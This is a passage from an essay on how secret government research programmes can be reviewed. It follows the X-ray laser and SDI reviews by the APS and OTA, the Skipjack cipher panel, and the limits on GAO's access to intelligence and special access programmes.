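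Wood's briefing to the CIA suggests that access to secret data may not settle such disputes. GAO found that his figures came from test results that Livermore later discovered to be wrong. At the time, the programme's leader also believed that the laser had reached the energy and efficiency Wood described. A reviewer with full access in April 1985 could have read the laboratory's current results and confirmed his figures. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to question the calibration, which requires the raw readings and knowledge of how the instrument behaved.

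Representative Fortney Stark called GAO's report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and demanded a retraction. GAO refused in 1989, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. The agency conceded that some of the Livermore scientists might have changed their minds since, but said it had verified that it "accurately reported what we were told at the time". That defends GAO's account of its interviews but doesn't show whether the scientists had been right. A House committee was also looking into allegations that GAO had "whitewashed" the affair, according to another *National Lab Briefs* item.

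### What a reader of the public version could check

The 1988 report gives a good account of who told what to whom. A reader can follow the dates of the letters, see that Woodruff wanted to correct two of them, and compare his private drafts with his later statements. The appendix also shows that GAO never judged the science.

The brackets mostly cover the quantities in dispute. For instance, Teller's letter to Nitze said when he expected to reach the first brightness goal, but the public version replaces the date with "in the foreseeable future". The same phrase replaces the dates in Woodruff's proposed correction and the laboratory's 1984 plan, so readers cannot tell whether the three original dates were close together or years apart. GAO says that the managers' estimates generally supported Teller's, but readers cannot check this.

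The public text does show one important difference between the two men. Woodruff's estimate depended on about $150 million a year in additional funding, without which he did not expect to reach even the first goal before the end of the century. The sentence GAO quotes from Teller on this point includes no such condition. People who agree on a date may therefore still disagree about what it would take to meet it.

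| Disputed point | What the public version gives | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between test and prediction | Both men's wording | The measurements and predictions |
| Time needed to reach the first brightness goal | Woodruff's funding condition | The dates |
| Super-Excalibur | Its status as largely theory in late 1984 | The brightness goal and Teller's exact timetable |
| Number of beams | That a manager used similar words | The number |
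| Energy and efficiency | That Livermore later corrected the results | The original and corrected figures |

### What became of the laser

The Goldstone test showed that the beam was less bright than Livermore had thought, according to Hecht, and efforts to focus it failed. The Strategic Defense Initiative turned to other weapons. Underground tests of X-ray lasers continued until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but they did not produce a weapon.

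This outcome favours Woodruff's judgement over Teller's, but it doesn't cleanly test every prediction, because the managers' estimates had assumed budgets that never arrived and Teller's timetable for Super-Excalibur was conditional. The research was not a complete failure. Hecht thinks Livermore can reasonably claim to have made the first X-ray laser, though he adds that the laboratory may never publish the results openly. Decades later, outsiders know roughly how the programme ended but still cannot inspect the measurements that decided it.

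### The reply from leaks and dissent

Outsiders did form sound doubts about the laser while the test data were secret. By the end of 1985, newspapers had reported that scientists at two weapons laboratories distrusted the brightness measurements, and Goldstone confirmed their doubts. Hecht lists several objections that did not depend on brightness and that anybody could raise from the 1981 leak alone. For example, a satellite would have to point 50 long, thin rods at 50 moving targets without the rods vibrating. X-rays also cannot easily penetrate the atmosphere, so the laser could attack missiles only after they had climbed into space.

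These objections gave good reasons to doubt that the weapon would be practical, but they could not show how bright the beam was, and the leaks conflicted on that point. The Los Angeles Times' *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests* reported that leading government scientists doubted whether Livermore had ever produced a usable X-ray laser. GAO's interviews a few months later found no doubt that the device had produced laser light. Perhaps the newspaper's sources meant only that the beam was too weak to use. Readers in 1985 could not tell whether those sources had a well-founded doubt about the beam's brightness or a much broader doubt that the device had produced laser light at all.

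Promoters of the laser also leaked information. The *Aviation Week* article put the laser's peak power at several hundred terawatts, which officials have never confirmed. In April 1985 Teller ran into Scheer at San Jose airport and volunteered good news about a secret test two weeks earlier, as Scheer recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?*. Wood published impressive power figures for another Livermore device, the free-electron laser, in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*. Several informed observers told the Los Angeles Times that his numbers were wrong, but said classification rules stopped them from giving the right ones. Andrew Sessler, a physicist who worked on that laser, complained to Batzel that his group could not publish its results. Secrecy therefore restrained the cautious scientists more than the enthusiasts, and a reader who averaged the leaks would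 have been too optimistic.

Dissent can also damage a scientist's career. Woodruff said that after he gave up his post, the laboratory demoted him to entry-level analyst, and the university later promised him a suitable position (the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*). After GAO's second report, Energy Secretary John Herrington said that scientists should fight out such disagreements inside the laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

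The leaks helped most by prompting someone with access to investigate. Scheer's article led to GAO's first review, and Woodruff's leaked grievance led to the second. But the original doubts came from people who had seen the secret measurements or knew the instruments. The X-ray laser programme had a rival laboratory checking its results and a senior manager willing to object. A smaller programme with neither could make the same calibration error without any outsider hearing of it.

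## The case for cleared reviewers who publish an unclassified report

The public learned of the best-founded doubts about the X-ray laser only through leaks. Outside reviewers with security clearances could report such doubts openly, as long as they left out classified information.

The arrangement works best when the reviewers argue for their conclusions from the open scientific literature, then check them against the secret record and tell the public whether anything in that record would change them. A reader can follow the published argument and has to take only that last statement on trust. The statement also reveals little to an adversary, who learns that there has been no secret breakthrough but not what any test showed. GAO's 1986 report on the X-ray laser gave readers less to check, because GAO could not explain the basis for its published conclusion.

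Two well-documented attempts at this arrangement concerned SDI. A third concerned a secret cipher that the government later published, so outsiders could check the reviewers' claims.

### The physicists' study of beam weapons

In November 1983 the Council of the American Physical Society (APS) authorised a study of directed-energy weapons, which damage their targets with beams of light or particles. The Council hoped that the study's panel would see classified information. Lubkin (1987) recounts in *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* that the Pentagon's research chief welcomed the idea, expecting an independent study to unite scientific opinion behind President Reagan's aims.

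Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the panel of 16. Several members worked for the armed forces or the weapons laboratories. The panel took no federal money. Two foundations gave $200,000 each, and the society paid the rest.

As a condition of access, the members had agreed to submit their report to the Defense Department for review before publishing it, according to Yoo's *Harvard Crimson* article *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*. On 25 September 1986 they sent the SDI office more than 800 double-spaced pages that they believed contained no secrets. In December the office told them that it considered roughly half of the report classified.

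Just before Christmas the two sides went through the text paragraph by paragraph. Panel members then rewrote the offending passages, often using their own calculations or citing open literature. Such rewriting can make a report better as well as safer, because a panel can print a figure it derives from published physics, and readers can check it.

In late January an SDI official said the report would probably appear within a couple of weeks. Instead, it was read by lawyers and classification officials at the SDI office, the State and Energy Departments, the three armed services and the Defense Secretary's office. On 21 March Patel received a version with passages cut. He and his colleagues refused to accept it because they thought those passages were crucial to the report's integrity. After negotiations, officials restored some of them. They asked for a few last changes on 10 April, and the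 society released the report on 23 April 1987, almost seven months after the panel submitted it.

Some panel members told Yoo anonymously that the Defense Secretary's office was holding the report back while Congress debated SDI's budget. They said the department's own security experts had already cleared it and that the head of the SDI office, General James Abrahamson, had urged its release. An SDI spokesman denied any political motive. The dates don't show who was right, but officials restored some passages after Patel objected, which suggests security had not required every cut.

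### A gap of several powers of ten

The panel asked how bright a beam would have to be to protect the whole country by destroying missiles from thousands of kilometres away, soon after their launch. It found that existing technology fell short of the required brightness by "orders of magnitude".

*Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, by Bloembergen, Patel and colleagues, gives a separate shortfall for each type of weapon in its summary. Lasers powered by burning hydrogen or deuterium with fluorine needed at least 100 times more power, and those based on iodine at least 100,000 times more. Excimer lasers, which fire short ultraviolet pulses from an electrically excited gas, had produced about 10 kilojoules in a pulse and needed at least 100 megajoules, or 10,000 times as much. Accelerators for beams of neutral atoms had to increase both their voltage and the share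 of time they could operate by a factor of 100.

The panel wrote that there was too little information to decide whether engineers could close the gaps, and it did not call any of these weapons impossible. It estimated that even an informed decision would need a decade or more of intensive research. Asked whether SDI would work, Patel said the panel didn't know "what 'it' is and what 'works' means". Parnas had gone further, arguing that nobody could ever trust the software, but the panel left software out of its study.

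### Pake's assurance

George Pake of the Xerox Corporation chaired a committee of six senior physicists that checked the report for the society. On 20 April he wrote to the society's Council that the committee had seen classified information and therefore knew that "the basic conclusions of the study will not be invalidated by any existing information" unavailable to the public. A panel confined to open papers, such as the one that reviewed Star Gate, could not have given that assurance.

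Pake called the officials' deletions "small but significant" and the share of the material affected "minuscule". In his view, the only significant loss was that the panel could not discuss in detail some of the countermeasures Soviet planners might use against the defence.

Four months earlier the SDI office had considered about half the text secret. The figure fell so far largely because the authors replaced classified passages with others on the same subjects. The proportion of a report withheld therefore depends heavily on when somebody measures it. It is also a poor guide to how important the missing material is, since a few pages on countermeasures could matter more to the success of a missile defence than a hundred on laser design.

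Pake's assurance covered only the basic conclusions about SDI. The panel did not estimate costs or calculate how well the separate parts would work together. Although its members had clearances, it also did not judge how well managers were running the research, which is one of the basic audit questions. Pake wrote that the programme's secrecy and breadth made such an evaluation unrealistic.

The society's proposal to the foundations had promised to cover the characteristics and effects of X-ray lasers, but not to evaluate the use of small nuclear explosions to power them, which it called "an inherently classified subject". A subcommittee reviewed the X-ray laser's progress, and the panel reported that scientists had demonstrated such a laser but that nobody had proved it could become a useful weapon. Scientists had already told GAO in 1986 that the device produced laser light. The panel did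 not say how bright the beam was.

### A security change that became an error

The panel's first conclusion mistakenly put the demonstrated power of hydrogen fluoride and deuterium fluoride lasers at more than 200 kilowatts, about a hundredth of the 20 megawatts required. A later chapter gave the demonstrated power as more than one megawatt, which would make the shortfall a factor of 20.

*Physics Today* (1987) traced the discrepancy to the security review. An early draft had the right number, but the SDI office altered it. Months later, officials allowed the panel to print the higher figure because *Aviation Week* had by then published it. The panel corrected the number in the chapter but forgot to correct it in the conclusion.

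Lowell Wood, the Livermore physicist who had briefed the CIA on the X-ray laser, and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos seized on the error. They asked why the report contradicted its own summary on such an important point, in a way that made missile defence look harder. The SDI office said that it had commented only on classification and that the content was the society's responsibility.

The panel should have noticed the inconsistency, but officials were first at fault for replacing a secret number with a misleading one. Unlike a blacked-out passage, the figure of 200 kilowatts gave readers no sign that officials had changed anything. Cleared reviewers can protect themselves by insisting that officials either approve a figure or leave a visible gap.

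### What the critics said

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization assembled a booklet of responses, *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), in which it called the individual chapters objective but the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It also considered the report out of date, because some technologies had since improved by several powers of ten. Researchers had, for instance, run a free-electron laser, which draws light from a beam of fast electrons, at visible wavelengths, and had built an ion source that produced 50 per cent more current than the particle beam needed. These were real advances in components, but none was a complete weapon at the required power. The government's own review also caused nearly seven months of the delay that had made the report look old.

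Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who chaired SDI's science advisory committee, told House Republicans that the report was "not worthy of serious consideration". He said it contained errors of up to a factor of 100, all of which made missile defence look harder. Wood and Canavan complained that the panel had not asked the SDI office for a technical review. They also said that two of the six members of Pake's committee had publicly opposed SDI and that two others had privately expressed deep reservations. Canavan later told Physics Today that the fault was "not in the panel's politics but in its math".

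The critics' best point was about the estimate of a decade or more. The SDI office noted that the body of the report contained no analysis to support a specific timetable. Petras Avizonis, an Air Force laser scientist on the panel, made a similar criticism to the *Albuquerque Tribune*. He called the ten-year figure a huge overgeneralisation, because some components were much more mature than others and the panel had not examined each one in great detail. He also stressed that the panel had found no basic scientific law that ruled the weapons out. Because the panel had issued its report unanimously, people who read only the report would not have guessed that a member doubted its best-known number.

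The day after the release, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (Holmes, 1987). Holmes correctly pointed out that the study covered only beam weapons, while the first SDI defences would probably rely on interceptors that destroyed missiles by hitting them. Pake had made the same point in his letter. This narrow scope limited what the study could show about near-term plans but did not weaken its findings on beams.

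Holmes also objected that the physicists doubted whether a defence in space could survive an attack, yet had published no serious analysis of Soviet countermeasures. The report had chapters on the Soviet threat and on survivability, but officials had made their most significant cuts to the material on countermeasures. Readers could not tell whether a passage lacked detail because the panel had done little analysis or because officials had removed it.

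The society's Council made matters worse on 24 April by issuing its own statement, which urged the government to make no early commitment to deploying SDI. This went well beyond what the panel had studied. The SDI office said at least several panel members had not been consulted. In a letter to Physics Today, the chairman of an earlier APS study on reactor accidents warned that a political statement issued so soon tended to downgrade the report.

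### What the published equations made possible

Park wrote in *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* that Wood and Canavan had made the only technical challenge to the study. In November 1987 Canavan and the panel's two chairmen argued over ten points in print. Their exchange shows that an unclassified report, unlike a bare verdict, can be disputed point by point in public.

One dispute concerned how much energy a ground-based excimer laser would need to destroy a missile. Both sides started with 5 kilojoules per square centimetre on the target (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987, *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*). Canavan assumed a spot with a radius of 10 centimetres, or about 314 square centimetres, which needs about 1.6 megajoules. He multiplied this by four, because three-quarters of the laser's energy would be lost on the way, and got roughly 6 megajoules.

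The panel had said 100 megajoules. Bloembergen and Patel replied that the beam would travel a long way through the atmosphere and between mirrors in space, spreading over an area at least 10 to 20 times larger. The missile would then need to receive about 25 megajoules, and the laser would need to produce about 100.

A reader without a clearance can follow every step and see that the dispute is about the size of the spot. Bloembergen and Patel concluded that the two sides agreed on the basic physics and equations but disagreed about which numbers to use. Secret measurements of beam spreading might have helped to choose between those numbers, but the published report had narrowed the dispute about whether beam weapons were practical to a few measurable quantities.

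### A report with three chapters missing

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the research office of Congress, did a broader study of SDI. Congress had asked from the start for classified and unclassified versions. It wanted to know whether the system was feasible, whether engineers could produce its software, and whether it could survive an attack by an enemy with similar technology.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) delivered the classified version of its report at the end of August 1987. The public version, *SDI* (1988), did not appear until the following May. In the preface, OTA complained that it had found the wheels of bureaucracy "to turn very slowly—when they turned at all", but it credited the SDI office with breaking the deadlock. Between late November and the end of March, the two offices revised the whole report and agreed on a complete text that neither considered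 classified. The Defense Department still refused to release the last three of the twelve chapters.

Chapter 10 covered ways to defeat a missile defence without destroying any of it. The other two chapters covered attacks on the defence's satellites and ways to protect them. OTA wrote that all three were written in general terms, without details that would help an adversary.

To show readers what they were missing, OTA printed the tables of contents of the withheld chapters and summarised their main conclusions in the first chapter. The public could learn that nuclear-armed missiles fired from the ground at satellites would threaten every planned stage of the defence, especially the first two, and that the Soviet Union could have many such missiles by the mid-1990s. SDI officials replied, in the same summary, that adequate protective measures could meet this threat. But the analysis that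 might have helped a reader choose between these opinions was in the withheld chapters.

OTA argued that the Defense Department's position "stifles rational public debate" and hid nothing that adversaries did not already know. An unclassified booklet that the SDI office had published a year earlier gives this complaint some support. It reprinted several pages in which Wood and Canavan argued that Soviet countermeasures such as faster-burning rockets, spinning missiles and protective coatings would each cost a great deal or achieve little. Outsiders cannot compare those pages with OTA's missing chapters, which may have contained more sensitive material. Still, the public could read a detailed case that countermeasures would fail, while Congress's own analysts could publish only their conclusions.

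The nine released chapters contained substantive findings. OTA reported that, on optimistic assumptions, the first stage might be ready between 1995 and 2000 and might destroy from a few to a modest fraction of attacking Soviet warheads. It expected dependable software to be very hard to produce because nobody could test it realistically. Parnas, a member of its advisory panel, held a similar view.

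OTA also found that the SDI office and its contractors had not seriously studied what would happen if both superpowers had comparable defences in space. Those defences might give each side a strong reason to strike first at the other's satellites. OTA was criticising the programme's planning, a subject the physicists had avoided. Reviewers can often publish such findings because saying that a programme has failed to study something need not reveal technical secrets.

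The two studies were less independent than they appear. Robert Clem and Jeremiah Sullivan sat on both the physicists' panel and OTA's advisory panel, and Michael May, an associate director at Livermore, served on Pake's committee and advised OTA. This overlap makes any agreement between the studies weaker evidence than it would be if they had no members in common.

Newspapers reported OTA's findings in April 1988, before the public version came out. The Heritage Foundation objected to this coverage in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988). OTA had written of a "significant probability" that the software would fail catastrophically, and some reporters took this to mean that failure was likely. The directors of OTA and the SDI office wrote a joint letter to the *Washington Post* to correct them. The Heritage Foundation was right that a significant probability of failure does not mean that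 failure is likely. But it also said that the chance of failure was remote, which does not follow, since a probability can be well below one half and still be large enough to worry about. Once the report was out, readers could judge this dispute from OTA's chapter on software, but they could not do the same for survivability.

### A secret cipher that anyone can now check

Nobody built the SDI system, so neither study has had a clean test. The review of a cipher called Skipjack has had one.

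A cipher scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. In April 1993 the American government proposed putting a cipher called Skipjack into chips for telephones and other devices. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had designed it. Two official agents would each hold part of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both parts. Because the NSA kept the cipher secret, the public could not tell whether the agency had also left a hidden weakness in it for its own use.

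The government invited 11 outside experts to examine Skipjack, on condition that they obtain clearances and speak publicly about their findings without revealing the details. Five accepted, including David Maher of AT&T, who was already working on a telephone that used the chip, and Ernest Brickell of Sandia, a government weapons laboratory. Such an invitation can attract people who are comfortable with the agency and put off its strongest critics, although nothing suggests that these five distorted their findings.

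The reviewers met for three days in June and three in July, and dated their report 28 July. According to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), Skipjack's designer explained every feature of the cipher to them, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team told them how its staff had tried to break it. The reviewers considered two kinds of attack.

In a brute-force attack, somebody tries every possible key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long and those of DES, the standard commercial cipher of the time, were 56 bits long, so Skipjack had 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would have to halve 24 times before breaking Skipjack cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993. That would take 36 years, and the panel saw no significant risk from brute force for 30 to 40 years. Anyone who knew the key length could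 have made this calculation without a clearance.

A shortcut attack exploits a flaw in the design, so the panel needed access to the secret design to look for one. It ran statistical tests to see whether the output looked random, checked for keys that weakened the encryption, and compared Skipjack with ciphers that the NSA used for classified messages. It also considered differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ.

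But a full evaluation would have taken many years of work, and the panel had only a few weeks, so it mainly reviewed the NSA's own design and evaluation process. NSA staff also helped to program and run the tests. The panel's confidence in the cipher therefore depended partly on the NSA's diligence and honesty. The panel was open about this, so readers could allow for it.

The panel found no significant risk of a shortcut and concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy. The government had other reasons to hide the design, including the risk that someone who knew it could build devices that worked with the official ones but shut the police out.

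### What happened when the cipher became public

Five years later, on 23 June 1998, the Department of Defense announced the NSA's decision to release Skipjack (*Encryption Formulas Declassified*, 1998). Schneier (1998) explains in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* that the NSA wanted to use a security product called Fortezza as software, and could do so only by declassifying Skipjack, the cipher inside it.

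The description of Skipjack appeared on a government website on 24 June. *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, a list kept by Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), dates their first analysis to the next day. By 2 July they could break a version with three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations removed. XOR is a simple way of combining strings of binary digits. Given 500 messages of the attacker's choosing, a personal computer could find the altered version's key in a few seconds.

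Their best attack on the real design used what they called impossible differentials. Skipjack scrambles each block of a message in 32 rounds. The researchers found a kind of difference between two messages that could never turn into a certain other difference after 24 of those rounds. An attacker can encrypt many pairs of messages, guess part of the key and work backwards. Any guess that would require the impossible change must be wrong, so with enough pairs the attacker can rule out every key but the right one.

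In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) used this method to attack a 31-round version in about 2⁷⁸ steps, a quarter of the work of trying every key. The method did not work directly on the full 32 rounds. Their survey of seven years of published attacks includes none that breaks the full cipher with far less work than trying every key.

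The panel's main judgements held up. Experts who wanted to break Skipjack had its full description, and the published work revealed neither a back door nor a practical weakness. This also supports the panel's view that the cipher's strength did not depend on secrecy. The panel's forecast about brute-force attacks runs to 2029 and depends on the price of computing, so it is little help in judging the quality of the review.

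The panel did not tell readers how narrow Skipjack's security margin was. "No significant risk" could describe a cipher that would still be safe with half its rounds removed, or one like Skipjack, for which removing a single round turned out to give an attacker a small advantage. The panel could hardly have predicted the attack, because nobody had yet developed a general method for finding impossible differentials over many rounds. But it could have recommended publishing the design so that more people could examine it.

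The largest gap in the review was that it had so far covered only the cipher, Skipjack. The panel wrote that a caller's security depended on the entire system, including how the agents stored their parts of the keys, what the police did with keys afterwards, and whether somebody could take a chip apart to learn its secrets. Some of this was still being designed, so the panel postponed it to a later report. A telephone user who heard only that five experts had approved Skipjack might have thought the whole proposal was sound.

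### How the three reviews divided secret from public

| | APS study | OTA report | Skipjack review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers saw | Classified information and briefings on beam weapons | Enough to write a classified report, but no official intelligence judgements of Soviet countermeasures | The complete cipher, its history and the NSA's account of its own tests |
| What they published | More than 800 typed pages of physics, estimates and conclusions | Nine chapters, plus a summary of the other three | Three conclusions, with the tests and reasoning behind them |
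| What stayed secret | Details of some countermeasures, and other small deletions | Three chapters on countermeasures and survival | The cipher's internal structure, until 1998 |
| Who decided | The SDI office, several departments and the armed services, after negotiation with the panel | The Defense Department, after the SDI office and OTA had agreed on a text | The NSA |
| How long it took | Almost seven months from submission to release | About eight months from the classified version to the public one | About five weeks from the first meeting to the dated report |

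The Skipjack panel was fastest partly because its question was narrow and its members could state the answer without describing the cipher. The physicists needed hundreds of pages of numbers, any of which an official might consider secret. They lost months, but their readers could follow and challenge the calculations, as Canavan did, while readers of the Skipjack report had to wait five years to do the same.

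In all three cases the government whose programme was under review also decided what the public could read, and no independent body settled disagreements. The reviewers' main protection was their freedom to object. The physicists had private money and could refuse a version they thought misleading. OTA worked for Congress and could criticise the Defense Department in its own preface. A panel hired by an agency under a contract that gives the agency the last word on the text may be unable to do either. Reviewers have the most bargaining power before they accept access, when they can still ask for a deadline, an outside referee for disputed passages, and the right to say publicly where officials made cuts.

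## The case for keeping oversight inside government

The physicists and OTA spent months negotiating over what they could publish. A government can avoid this by letting only cleared officials, auditors and legislators judge a secret programme, and by publishing little of what they find.

People who favour keeping oversight inside government start from the risk of disclosure, which grows with every person who reads the classified material. Suppose each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of revealing a secret, carelessly or deliberately, and that these chances are independent. With 100 readers, the chance that at least one reveals it within a year is about 10 per cent. With 1,000 readers, it is about 63 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures, but adding readers is very unlikely to make a secret safer. A Department of Defense (2013) instruction, since replaced, limited the number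 of people with access to special access programmes to the minimum needed to carry them out.

In *Statement for the Record*, Christopher Fox (2026) told the House intelligence committee about a recent leak. Fox is the inspector general of the American intelligence agencies and investigates waste and misconduct from inside the government. He said that one intelligence office had shared a draft classified memorandum with the leaders of another agency. The draft then reached at least three more government bodies, and its contents appeared in the press. Because the draft spread through government offices, the case supports limiting the number of readers more than it supports excluding auditors in particular.

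Supporters can also argue that secret oversight is more thorough. Cleared auditors and legislators can discuss a programme's weaknesses in full. If a reviewer discovers how an enemy could blind a missile defence, the engineers need the details to fix the flaw, but publishing them would help the enemy far more than the public.

Inspectors also check whether a programme is keeping its own secrets, a benefit that the argument about disclosure overlooks. GAO's *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986) compared two sets of secret papers at the same contractor. Government inspectors examined the controls on Lockheed's ordinary classified work twice a year, and GAO found those controls well managed. The controls on the special access papers were poorly managed, and Lockheed could not account for some of the documents. One contractor is little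 evidence about the rest, but GAO reported in 1989 that the number of contracts the military had exempted from the Pentagon's usual security inspectors had grown from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987. Under current Department of Defense rules, the successor to that inspection service will give up its role in special access programmes altogether by July 2029, and each part of the department will choose another office to do the inspecting.

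### What the law lets GAO see

Federal law gives GAO a broad right to agency records and requires it to keep them as confidential as the agency head must. But its power to enforce that right is narrower, as Hinton (2001) explained to two House subcommittees in *Central Intelligence Agency*. GAO can ask a federal court to order an agency to produce a record, but not if the record concerns activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or if a statute specifically exempts it. The president or the budget director can also block a lawsuit over certain internal deliberations and law enforcement files by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

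GAO therefore has a legal right to many intelligence records but cannot force anyone to hand them over. In practice it depends on the agency's cooperation or on pressure from Congress. The right does not extend to certain confidential or emergency CIA payments. The CIA director can certify these without producing receipts, and only the intelligence committees may review them.

In 2010 the House of Representatives passed an amendment that would have given GAO all the intelligence information its head considered necessary for reviews requested by committees with jurisdiction over intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The White House had threatened a veto. The final law instead required the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, to write the rules for GAO's access.

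### Intelligence Community Directive 114

Those rules are in *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that took effect on 30 June 2011. It starts from a presumption of cooperation "to the fullest extent possible" with the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. Each agency head decides on GAO's requests case by case, and only for information that the agency itself produced.

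| What GAO asks for | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| Finished intelligence reports relevant to a review, facts about running a government-wide programme, public information | Generally provide it |
| Material within the intelligence committees' purview, for a review of "core" activities | Generally withhold it |
| Material for a review of anything else | Decide case by case |
| Intelligence sources and methods, covert action | Withhold it |
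| Material on a programme paid for from the national intelligence budget | Not refuse for that reason alone |

The "core" activities include intelligence collection, analysis, analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations and intelligence funding. Agencies may not categorically deny GAO access. If they decide not to release a particular item, they must work with GAO to look for another way to meet the request. If that fails, they must promptly send GAO a written justification and copy it to ODNI.

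GAO must also explain the purpose of each request in writing, name the staff who will see the material, and show that they have clearances and, if they will keep any papers, a secure place to store them.

GAO can show Congress a written refusal, but it can take a dispute only to more senior officials in the same agency, because the directive doesn't provide for anyone outside the agency to settle it. Despite the ban on categorical denial, an agency can consider each request separately and refuse every one under the "core" exclusion. If an intelligence agency trained an AI model to analyse intercepted messages, its officials could plausibly call the model an analytical technique and its budget intelligence funding, so GAO would have a better chance of reviewing how the agency managed the building that housed the computers.

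Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, called the "core" passage "the key area in the directive that gives us concern". He wrote in a letter, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*, that agencies had refused GAO before by taking a "very expansive view" of what counted as intelligence. He still welcomed the directive overall because it set a presumption of cooperation and required timely answers. A congressional official told the Federation that he had read the "core" sentence dozens of times and "come away with a different take every time".

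The regulation that the CIA issued in October 2011 to carry out the directive supports Dodaro's concern. *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (McClanahan, 2022) quotes the regulation's list of subjects on which the CIA should generally give GAO nothing. The list omits the word "core" and adds "intelligence capabilities related to national intelligence activities", which could cover almost any technical project at the agency.

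### Entry to special access programmes

The Defense Department has its own rule for its most closely guarded programmes. A 2010 directive said GAO staff "shall be granted" access if they had the right clearance and the director of the department's special access office agreed after consulting senior members of a defence or intelligence committee. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* pointed out that the Pentagon issued the directive while the White House was threatening to veto a similar role for GAO in intelligence.

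The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) replaced an earlier directive on 12 September 2024. Under an instruction that took effect the same day, officials "may grant" eligible Government Accountability Office (GAO) staff access for specific projects. The director must first consult the chairman and senior opposition member of the defence committees, unless Congress has assigned GAO the work by law.

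The change from "shall" to "may" matters less than it appears, because the director could already refuse under the old wording. The exception for tasks set by law is more useful. If Congress required a GAO audit of a secret AI programme by statute, the department would no longer have to consult the committees about admitting the auditors, although an official would still have to approve each one.

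### GAO's record inside secret programmes

GAO has reviewed the Pentagon's secret programmes for decades, including the X-ray laser. In 1988 it found that the Pentagon could not count its special access programmes, had no clear definition of one, and had no central office that knew about all of them. Officials had declined, for security reasons, to keep a complete list. They had also created programmes by citing how sensitive the work was, without showing that normal security would fail to protect it.

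According to the Congressional Research Service (1989), the defence act for fiscal 1988 and 1989 required the Secretary of Defense to report all existing special access programmes to Congress and to justify new ones every year.

For a second report, in 1989, GAO examined about 30 programmes that were developing or buying equipment. The number of Defense Department bodies auditing and inspecting such programmes had risen from two to eight since 1978. But auditors had trouble getting their staff admitted in time, and the Air Force and Navy had not been sending the required annual security and audit reports to the responsible Pentagon official. The department proposed to report serious failures to comply "as needed". GAO objected that this was not enough because the failures had gone on too long.

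These findings give the insiders' case some support. Auditors with access found a basic failure of control that no outsider could have documented, and they published a summary without exposing any programme. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) compared the cost, delays and performance of special access programmes with those of other programmes.

The CIA has been far less open to GAO. After 1947 GAO audited the agency's ordinary payments, and in the late 1950s it proposed to examine whether CIA programmes were efficient and effective. The CIA's director agreed but restricted what the auditors could see. In May 1961 the Comptroller General decided that the restrictions made proper reviews impossible. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee agreed in July 1962 that GAO should withdraw, and GAO stopped auditing the CIA that year. Hinton told Congress in 2001 that GAO had done no audit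 work there since.

According to Hinton, the CIA usually helped when GAO wanted its opinion of a foreign threat, and once arranged a meeting about chemical and biological weapons within two weeks. It let GAO staff read some national intelligence estimates and take notes, but not keep copies. It refused to tell GAO how many classified computer systems it had and what kind they were. An auditor of a secret AI project would need that sort of inventory at the start. When GAO reviewed intelligence estimates about missiles, officials at three other departments said the CIA had asked them not to cooperate.

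According to Hinton, the CIA refused GAO's requests when it thought they implied oversight of the agency. The refusals did not depend on how secret the material was. Many GAO staff already had the necessary clearances, and the CIA showed cleared auditors some secret assessments while refusing them basic administrative facts. This weakens the argument that the CIA refused because it feared disclosure. GAO also bore some responsibility, since it had decided not to press for more access, partly because the intelligence committees seldom asked it to review the CIA.

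For a review of how intelligence agencies disciplined their staff, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency let GAO see individual personnel files, but the CIA would not. Stanley Moskowitz, a CIA official, acknowledged the difference in a 1994 memorandum, writing that defence agencies "do not adopt the 'hard line' CIA approach". What GAO can learn about a secret AI programme may therefore depend heavily on which agency runs it.

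### What inspectors general and committees can reach

Supporters of keeping oversight inside government can answer that GAO was never meant to be the main check on intelligence. The president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including those that GAO may not examine.

The intelligence community's inspector general has a stronger legal right than GAO to see secret records. According to Fox, the law gives his office direct access to the information, people and facilities it needs, and no agency may refuse him solely because something is classified or belongs to a restricted compartment. The Defense Department has its own inspector general, whose staff can follow up tips from inside secret programmes. That office's *Allegations Relating to the Security Controls on Two Air Force Programs* (1999) came from an audit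 prompted by a hotline complaint about two special access programmes.

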